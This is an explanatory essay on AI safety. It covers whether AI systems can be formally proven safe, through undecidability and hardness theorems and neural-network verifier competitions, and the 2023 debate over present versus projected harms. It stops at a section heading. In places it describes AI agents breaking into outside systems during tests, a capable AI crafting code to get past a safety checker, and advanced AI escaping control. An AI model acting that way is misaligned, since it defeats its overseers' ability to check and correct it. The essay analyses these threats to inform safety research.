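# Proof, testing and priorities in AI safety: whether AI systems can be proven safe, and whether present harms should come before projected ones

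## The two disputes and who stands where

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether caused by faults in a system, by the people who use it or by a system that its operators can no longer control. Computer scientists have long disagreed over whether an AI system can be mathematically proven safe or whether testing is the best assurance available. Researchers, campaigners and company heads have also long disagreed over which harms to address first. Some would start with harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and fabricated pornography, while others would start with catastrophes that have not happened but could be far worse.

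### Proof, testing and learned systems

A program that runs a thermostat might have three rules: below 19 degrees, switch the heater on; above 21, switch it off; in between, leave it as it was. The owner wants to be sure that the heater is always off once the program has handled a reading above 21. That requirement is a *specification*, the exact statement of the property that a proof or test is meant to establish. The proof is that any reading above 21 falls under only the second rule, which switches the heater off. This covers every reading above 21, including those nobody will ever try. *Formal verification* does the same on a larger scale, using mathematical deduction to prove that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property.

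A tester would feed in some readings and watch the heater. Suppose the programmer had typed 31 instead of 21. Tests at 15, 20 and 35 degrees would all pass, but the heater could still be running in a room at 28. Someone attempting the proof would find the mistake, because no rule switches the heater off between 21 and 31.

The proof also has a weakness, because it covers the sensor's readings rather than the room's actual temperature. If the sensor hangs in a cold draught, the heater stays on in a hot room even though the theorem is still true. Every proof about a system similarly rests on assumptions about the equipment and its surroundings. The computer scientist Donald Knuth joked about this in 1977, when he warned readers about bugs in some code because "I have only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted in University of Washington lecture slides, 2014).

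Handwritten rules do badly at sorting photographs from a car's camera into those with a pedestrian and those without. Engineers instead collect labelled photographs and run a training procedure, which gradually adjusts millions of numbers in a program until its outputs mostly match the labels. The result is a *learned system*, whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training on data rather than rules written by a programmer. The large language models behind chatbots are learned systems with many more numbers.

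The engineers can read every one of those numbers, but they have no design to compare them with. No line of the program refers to legs or coats, and when the classifier overlooks a man under an umbrella, nobody can point to the faulty line. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describe the knowledge in such models as stored in "an inscrutable black-box form". Writing the specification is also difficult. To turn "never overlook a pedestrian" into a mathematical statement, someone must define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and the engineers trained the system because they had no such definition.

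So engineers test, but tests cover very few of the possible inputs. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave an example in *On the reliability of programs*, a lecture on conventional computing. His university had a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At 2¹⁴ a second, trying them all would take about 30,000 years. Any feasible sample would miss whole classes of critical cases, so he concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". The classifier has far more possible inputs than the multiplier. Even for greyscale pictures only 28 pixels square, with 256 shades to a pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possibilities, a number with 1,889 digits.

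Size is a second problem. Dijkstra pointed out that if a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about pᴺ. A program with a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box, so that a few cases could stand for all the rest. He also gave up on proving arbitrary programs correct after they were written. He argued that programmers should write only what he called "intellectually manageable programs", whose correctness a person can follow. A trained network is close to the opposite, because training produces it and nobody writes it with a proof in mind.

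Tegmark and Omohundro propose a similar solution. They argue that proof is the only path to controllable *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed human cognitive abilities over a wide range of tasks. Because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify directly, they want AI to discover algorithms and knowledge, further AI tools to turn these into code that carries a machine-checkable proof, and hardware that runs only such code. A system that remains inscrutable would have to supply a proof for each action it recommends. They are confident in this approach because proofs are easy to check, though hard to find (one existing checker takes 300 lines of Python), and because no intelligence, however great, can prove a falsehood. Later proposals similar to theirs are called *guaranteed safe AI*.

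Most safety researchers at the companies that build the leading models instead practise *empirical safety*, in which confidence rests on tests, adversarial probing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), monitoring and operating experience. Much of the appeal of these methods is that they apply to existing systems. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort to tune networks towards human preferences valuable but inadequate. They too regard large language models as poor candidates for proof, so the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can build provable replacements or checks that serve the same purpose, and whether anyone can write down the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro begin with easier requirements, such as keeping intruders without valid credentials out of a computer, and leave ones like "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

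### The exchange of 2023

Specialists had argued over priorities for years. The dispute reached the newspapers in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and also of *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. The letter's page lists 31,810 signatures.

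The signatories also wanted safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and wanted confidence in a system to rise with the size of its possible effects. They cited as legal precedent an international principle that AI systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". This principle is much weaker than the standard it was meant to support, and the letter includes no explanation of how a laboratory would meet that standard.

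The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Its authors include the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They did not welcome the citation, and on 31 March they replied through the DAIR Institute (2023), the research organisation that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but rejected the letter's emphasis on "hypothetical risks". They wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms: exploited workers and appropriated data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They asked for laws that compel companies to disclose training data and model architectures. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active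 harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke publicly about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered that experts had been warning of AI's present risks for many years and that the public should focus on those. Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Extinction is the extreme case of *existential risk*, which also includes any permanent and drastic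 loss of humanity's prospects. The Center added in the same release that addressing the harms people already feel is "crucial", which accounts of the episode tend to omit.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It said that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This argument applies to an executive who expects disaster from the next model, but not to a signatory who expects the danger in fifteen years and wants preparations to begin.

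In June the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* published *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them, and that talk of doomsday lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They also said that consultations such as the coming British summit on AI must include researchers who study the harms and representatives of the communities at risk, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a blog post hostile to the editorial. Some people on the other side refused to choose between present harms and future ones. In August two safety researchers, Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, accepted the catastrophic risk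 and still wanted present harms discussed.

### Names for the two kinds of harm

Much of the 2023 argument was about vocabulary. Among the critics, writers in The Conversation called general and superhuman AI "speculative" and urged readers to attend to tangible risks instead. The DAIR authors preferred "hypothetical" and "imaginary", and an essay in Scientific American used "imagined". Using any of these words prejudges the evidence. "Projected" is more neutral. *Projected harms* are those that people infer from arguments, experiments or trends but that nobody has yet seen at the feared scale. *Present harms* are those already on record, such as wrongful denials of benefits, discrimination or abuse imagery. Projected harms can become present ones as events occur, and the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests, are close to the boundary.

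The usual alternative labels are no better. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that "near term" is inaccurate for discrimination, which will continue for the foreseeable future, and can make people who work on it sound short-sighted. "Long term" makes the other side sound far-sighted, and the harms it describes may come sooner than the label suggests. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased policing tool doesn't threaten the safety of the people it affects.

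### Who stands where

Bristow and colleagues argue that the division into two camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment", is a caricature. Members of both distrust the companies' commitment to responsible AI and support many of the same policies. Other positions fit neither camp. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distrust forecasts of catastrophe and favour resilience, meaning defences and institutions that limit the damage whatever goes wrong. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, expects advanced AI to escape control and thinks that proof will not prevent it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast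 interview: permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and formal verification can approach certainty but not reach it.

| Who | What would show that a system is safe | Which harms come first |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Machine-checked proof | Loss of control, extinction |
| Empirical researchers at the laboratories | Tests, adversarial probing, monitoring | Loss of control, alongside misuse |
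| Yampolskiy | Nothing can guarantee it permanently | Loss of control |
| Gebru and Bender, for the DAIR Institute | No side on proof; disclosure of data and architectures | Present harms |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No single guarantee; resilience when systems fail | Sceptical of catastrophe forecasts |
| Müller and Spielkamp, for AlgorithmWatch | No side on proof; impact assessments and investigations | Present and near-future harms, without dismissing long-term ones |

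The argument about proof is mostly between people who agree that loss of control is a serious danger. Those who put present harms first have largely stayed out of it, and they ask for empirical measures: disclosure, assessments and investigations.

It is less clear how far the second dispute is about values. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. Bristow and colleagues also find a root disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but they identify a moral one too. One party wants to protect the greatest number of people, including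 future people, while the other gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. The podcast study is weak evidence against this moral difference because it compared optimists and pessimists about extinction, not people who disagree about whose suffering should come first.

### What evidence, and from whom

Both disputes raise the question of how much evidence is enough and who has to supply it. When a company wants to release a system, people who agree on little else broadly agree that the burden falls on the builder. The signatories of the pause letter wanted justified confidence before anyone develops a more powerful model. The DAIR authors hold the companies that build and deploy tools responsible for making them safe. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, in which a manufacturer must satisfy a regulator before it sells anything. These groups differ over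 what the builder should have to show, from a published description of the training data to a mathematical proof.

There is no such agreement about claims of danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. His example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who warned about its seals. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk near 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The burden of proof then falls on those who would dismiss the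 danger, and Price does not think the editors of *Nature* came close to meeting it.

The rule needs a probability, and Müller and Spielkamp object to the existing estimates. They argue that figures for AI catastrophe come from polling experts about something without precedent, so they are personal judgments that only look like data. Price replies to a similar objection that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers often have to work with rough expert opinion. He is right, but he concedes that his comparison favours the critics on one point, because the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, while nobody has yet built the machine that the AI forecasters fear.

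## What impossibility and hardness theorems rule out

People who doubt that AI systems can be proven safe often cite Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem does limit verification, but less than several papers about AI suggest, and some newer impossibility claims contain mistakes.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a program's behavior, not its code. On any input, a program either stops with an output or runs forever, so it computes a *partial function*, a rule that assigns each input at most one output. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on that function, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never outputs the word UNLOCK" is both semantic and non-trivial. "Is at most 100 lines long" is not semantic, because two programs that behave identically can differ in length.

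Rice proved that for every non-trivial semantic property, no procedure can finish and correctly report, for every program, whether the program has that property. Computer scientists call such questions *undecidable*.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable in 1936. If a procedure called HALTS could always report correctly whether any given program would eventually stop on any given input, a programmer could use it to write a program called CONTRARY. CONTRARY takes the text of a program and uses HALTS to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. It then loops forever if the report is "stops", and stops if the report is "runs forever". When CONTRARY is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever HALTS reports, so HALTS is wrong about it and therefore cannot exist.

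Next, suppose a company claims to have a checker that decides, for every program, whether it will ever output UNLOCK.

1. Pick any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program, W, that ignores its own input, runs M on w without showing the results, and outputs UNLOCK if M ever stops.
3. If M stops on w, then W outputs UNLOCK and is unsafe. If M runs forever, W never reaches its last line and is safe.
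4. Give the text of W to the checker. A verdict of "unsafe" means that M stops on w, and "safe" means that it does not.

Writing W is mechanical, and nobody has to run it. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every M and w. Since that is impossible, the checker cannot exist.

The same argument works for other semantic properties. A program that runs forever on every input either has the property or lacks it. Let G be any program that differs from it in this respect, and let W be a program that runs M on w and then behaves exactly like G. If M stops, W computes the same function as G; otherwise it computes the same function as the endless program. Correctly deciding whether W has the property would therefore also decide whether M stops.

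For a rule such as "never output UNLOCK", anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see it break the rule, but no amount of watching can show that a program will stay safe forever. In the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) builds on this to prove that no set of finite, machine-checkable certificates can cover all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. For two other rules, that the output must not depend on a secret and that every request must eventually get an answer, certificates cannot cover all the violations either. The proof assumes that programs are written in a language that can express any computation and that they have no limit on running time.

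None of this prevents a proof about one particular program, such as the thermostat's, but some programs are very hard to prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving the program safe would prove the conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742. They have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so the program will pass any test of ordinary length.

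### Three ways around it

Omohundro responds to the halting problem by arguing that engineers can design programs to be provably safe and nobody has to run the rest, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary software. Rice's theorem doesn't contradict him, since no engineer with this aim would write W. But his answer applies only to software designed to be proven safe, so it doesn't cover existing language models.

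Another way is to accept any program for inspection but let the verifier reject some safe ones. A verifier is *sound* if it never approves an unsafe system and *complete* if it approves every safe one. By Rice's theorem, no verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete for every program. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, a verifier could reject every program whose text contains an UNLOCK instruction, including harmless programs in which the instruction is on a line that never runs. The Linux operating system has a more refined verifier of this kind for small extensions to its core, which admits only those it can prove safe.

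Every sound checker fails to approve some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. A standard technique gives a program access to its own text, so a programmer can write one that runs the checker on itself and takes a forbidden action, such as opening a safe, only if the checker approves. A sound checker cannot approve this program, because approval would cause the forbidden action. The program therefore never takes that action, so it is safe but unapproved. In his trials, the program was about 940 characters longer than the checker.

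How many other safe programs a checker fails to approve depends on the checker and the programs. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a toy language, and his sound methods determined whether 98.2% of them were safe, with no errors. A cruder rule, which approved a machine only if it contained no forbidden operation, accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

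Developers can also bound the running time and the inputs. It is decidable whether a program outputs UNLOCK within a million steps on a given list of inputs, because someone can run it and see. The Ethereum blockchain caps the computation in each transaction for a similar reason. Both bounds are needed. For example, a program could take an input n, run M for n steps, and output UNLOCK if M has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but it is safe on every input only if M never stops.

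Pérez-Acle proves that even when programs are limited to T steps, any checker that is always right must spend roughly T steps on some of them, because a program can run a faster checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. In the worst case, therefore, infallible inspection is not much faster than running the program in a sealed environment. The finite memory of real computers does not help much either, because m bits of memory have 2ᵐ possible states.

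Such programs are rare among random ones. In a sample of 2.2 million, Pérez-Acle found that 1.6% were unsafe. A 64-step test missed two of the unsafe programs, and a 128-step test missed none. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about code from a capable AI system trying to get past the checker, since such a system would not pick its instructions at random.

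### Why a fixed network is decidable but hard to check

A trained network with fixed numbers is much simpler than an arbitrary program, because a basic network does the same finite amount of arithmetic for every input. Many networks consist of *rectified linear units*, each of which adds up weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the whole network reduces to a linear formula. A verifier can check every pattern with standard methods for linear problems, and this always correctly determines whether any input in a bounded region leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one.

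In a peer-reviewed 2017 conference paper, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a neural network has a bad input is *NP-complete*. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the solution is a bad input, and checking it means running the network once. Every problem in NP can be quickly translated into any NP-complete problem, so a quick method for one NP-complete problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

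The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has m switches and n conditions of the form "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". Deciding whether some setting of the switches meets all the conditions is a standard NP-complete problem. In a simplified version of the translation, the network takes one number x between 0 and 1 for each switch. For each condition, it adds three numbers (x where the condition lists a switch as on, 1 − x where it lists one as off) to get a total s, and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s). When every x is 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Two more units per switch compute |x − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of all these values, which can reach n + m/2 only if every x is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. Proving that the output always stays below n + m/2 is therefore the same as proving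 that the puzzle has no solution.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, every verifier that is always correct will take impractically long on some networks, but the theorem doesn't establish how common those networks are. Engineers routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design. Researchers have to find out by experiment how large a trained network practical verifiers can handle.

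Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that the worst case is the right one to consider for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad aims will search for the rare inputs on which safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers every input. But the worst case in a hardness theorem is the hardest network to verify, not the most dangerous input, and searching for a network's weak points doesn't make the network harder to verify.

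Yao's preprint has its own hardness theorem, which assumes a system flexible enough to represent any logical formula over m input bits. The proof is standard and works for error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao claims that once a system is complex enough, the theorem covers the tolerances that high-stakes uses require, such as one failure in a billion. But greater complexity lowers the 2⁻ᵐ threshold. With 30 or more input bits, it is smaller than one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't cover that tolerance. With fewer than 30 bits, a computer can try every input, since there are at most about 537 million.

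Yao also claims that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible parameter settings, so training would almost never find one. But the proof treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the parameters, so a network with some margin to spare stays safe under every sufficiently small change to them. That network therefore lies in a region of safe networks with positive volume. Yao's experiment also gives the theorem little support, since 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the paper's safety threshold.

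In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) reports that checking whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning under a set of constraints is also NP-complete. The paper is a short account of work in progress, published in peer-reviewed conference proceedings, and it only outlines the proof. Young also argues that no specification can capture all the information in a concept like harm. But the inequality he cites allows a specification to capture all of it, so the incompleteness is an assumption about the concept, not a mathematical result.

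### Applying the theorems to advanced AI

The best-known application is the peer-reviewed paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It describes a program that runs M on w and then harms humans, which is the same construction as W with a different last step. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will do harm.

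Applying this to a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, takes a further assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that the machine can simulate any program on any input and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. Their conclusion also requires that the machine will carry out the harm whenever the simulated program reaches that instruction. An interpreter can simulate any program but skip the harmful instruction every time, and its programmer can prove that it does.

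They also reject restricting attention to verifiable programs, arguing that programmers will write superintelligent machines in languages that can express any computation. But the thermostat's three rules would be just as easy to verify in such a language. They conclude that the best possible outcome is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A sound checker can do better on the errors that matter most, since it never approves a harmful machine and errs only by refusing harmless ones.

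*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the general objection that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones and have verified an operating system. Fox's 2024 preprint, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes this use of the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues state it as if it covered every non-trivial property of a machine, which would make even the length of a program undecidable.

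Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed impossibility results for AI in a peer-reviewed 2023 article in *ACM Computing Surveys*. They concluded that the results based on logical deduction rule out a 100% guarantee of security, but warned that hidden assumptions limit the use of some theorems. Their conclusion is right for a guarantee that must cover every possible system, but too strong for a single system designed to be provably secure.

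In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Gabriel Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from restricted architectures that always stop. Inputs would have a fixed length, so that exact evaluation is possible in principle. This assumes that a useful AI system fits within those restrictions.

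In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It implies that no procedure can certify a safety property across all possible finite machines. But a developer needs a certificate for the machine it has built, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this problem is decidable, although deciding it may take too long. His argument works only if that machine might turn itself into any other finite machine.

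Incompleteness theorems, which concern what a formal system can prove, have also been applied to AI safety. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a million zeros have low complexity and a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any fixed, sound proof system there is a bound such that the system can never prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds it. In the preprint *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) applies this result to records of an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. He proves that for any fixed system there is a bound such that the system cannot prove that a record both complies with the policy and has a complexity above that bound.

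This theorem is correct, but only because the second half of the statement is unprovable on its own. Hasan concludes that compliance cannot be proven for some sufficiently complex records, which does not follow. Suppose the policy is that a car's commanded speed must stay below 30, and a record contains a million random digits of sensor data and a command of 20. The record is very complex, but proving that it complies takes one comparison. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead, but if his conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

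### Systems that rewrite themselves

A certificate for an AI system may no longer apply once the system changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita claims in a preprint that no algorithm can tell whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next change, and that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

He proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether a change leaves its safety status the same. But a program that is unsafe both before and after the change also counts as unchanged, so the difficulty may lie entirely in finding out whether the program is safe now, which his conclusion takes as known. His own example shows this. The property is "gives an output for every input", and the change removes every output except the one for input 0. No program has the property afterwards, so anyone who knows that a program has it now also knows,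 without any computation, that the change will remove it. The broader claim also fails. A thermostat that picks a new switch-off point between 20 and 22 degrees every night never stops changing, but its owner can still prove that the heater will always be off after a reading above 22.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) make a more careful argument about a gate that accepts or rejects each update a system proposes to itself. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other update. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on the update's own code and performs well only if the gate rejects it. They acknowledge that, for a single gate, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The result assumes that the gate must be right about every program, including those that contain a copy of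 the gate, and must judge them on behaviour with no time limit. The paper is a preprint, but they also supply proofs of its three main theorems for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

Moser and colleagues also prove that a gate fails in the same way if it makes random choices and only has to be right two-thirds of the time on each update. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), another preprint, instead requires the chance of error to shrink over time. Suppose that at step n the gate wrongly accepts a dangerous change with probability 1/(n + 1)² and accepts a real improvement with probability 1/(n + 1). The probabilities of accepting a dangerous change add up to less than 0.65 over any number of steps, while the sum for real improvements grows without limit. The system keeps improving and may never accept a dangerous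 change. Whether a gate can meet this requirement depends on how well it tells the two kinds of change apart.

Moser and colleagues recover firm guarantees by limiting the length of each evaluation and the number of proposed updates. The gate can then simulate every evaluation and find an improvement whenever the proposals include one. But it measures improvement by the score from these limited evaluations, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises at every step while the system's true performance falls.

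## Proofs about trained networks: methods and measured results

The hardness theorems don't establish how well verifiers do on trained networks. Researchers have been measuring this since 2017, and verifiers do much better than the worst case suggests, though on properties far narrower than "safe".

### Bounding the output of a small network

Suppose a trained network sets a heater's power, in kilowatts, from two sensor readings x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden rectified linear units, h₁ and h₂:

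- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- power = h₁ − h₂

The owner wants a proof that the power never exceeds 2.5 kilowatts, the most the fuse can take. *Interval bound propagation* computes a range that contains every possible value at each layer, one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The total inside h₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The power can't exceed the largest h₁ minus the smallest h₂, which is 2 − 0 = 2. That is below 2.5, so the proof is complete. It covers every possible pair of readings and takes only a few additions.

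With a 1.5-kilowatt fuse, the same calculation is inconclusive. It shows that the power never exceeds 2, but the power might still exceed 1.5. The bound is loose because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. But h₁ reaches 2 only when both readings are 1, and then h₂ is 1, not 0. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes errors of this type as "stupid mistakes", but adds that such methods work well in practice.

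*Branch-and-bound* splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. Here the split is on whether the second unit is off or on:

1. Off: x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 and h₂ is 0. The power equals x₁ + x₂, so it is at most 1.
2. On: x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. The power is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is exactly 1.

The power therefore never exceeds 1, so the smaller fuse is safe. The first unit needed no split because its total is never negative, which left two cases instead of four. In a larger network, bounds often show that many units need no split, so a verifier can avoid checking all 2³⁰⁰ patterns of a 300-unit network. If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again, either on another unit or by cutting an input's range in half. If the property is false, the search may find a *counterexample*, an input that violates it. In the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with every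 unit.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Since max(0, t) is always at least t, h₂ is at least x₁ + x₂ − 1. The power is therefore at most 1, and no split is necessary. The leading verifiers pass linear bounds like this one through the network instead of plain ranges, and split only where these bounds are too loose.

### From aircraft advisories to the yearly competition

In the 2017 paper that proved the NP-completeness result, Guy Katz and colleagues also supplied the field's standard test case, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. Its 45 networks each have 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters set by training. The five inputs describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for turn advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. One property to verify is that the system never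 selects "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In July 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per check, and three verifiers solved all 186. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure means that some input in the stated range breaks the property, not that a collision occurs. A proof about the advisory also doesn't establish that an aircraft following it will miss the other one.

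The competition's main track had 3,373 such problems, with average time limits ranging from 20 seconds to 20 minutes depending on the set. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
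| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel of a photograph to change. The transformers, which share their architecture with language models, have less than a thousandth as many parameters and were much harder to verify. Their proposers had also removed the easy problems, so 61.5% underestimates the share of randomly chosen pictures a verifier could handle.

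A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 entrants received penalties, which the organisers give for wrong verdicts and for missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 penalties, mainly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94, and nnenum had 58. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems in which its own team had hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss.

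These counts may be too low. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If no verifier finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. Ladner and colleagues note that this set contains few known violations and may not expose faulty verifiers. That, along with ACT's ten penalties elsewhere, is good reason to doubt its perfect score. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

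Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The result is some evidence that AI can help write verifiers, but it doesn't prove that Vibecheck is sound.

A subtler problem is that many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while a computer running the network rounds at every step. If the network only barely satisfies a property in exact arithmetic, rounding can make it fail, so the proof may not hold for the network as it runs. For 2026 the organisers specified exactly which software runs the networks and stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the permitted range. This made the scoring repeatable, but they acknowledge that the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic remains.

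### Randomized smoothing

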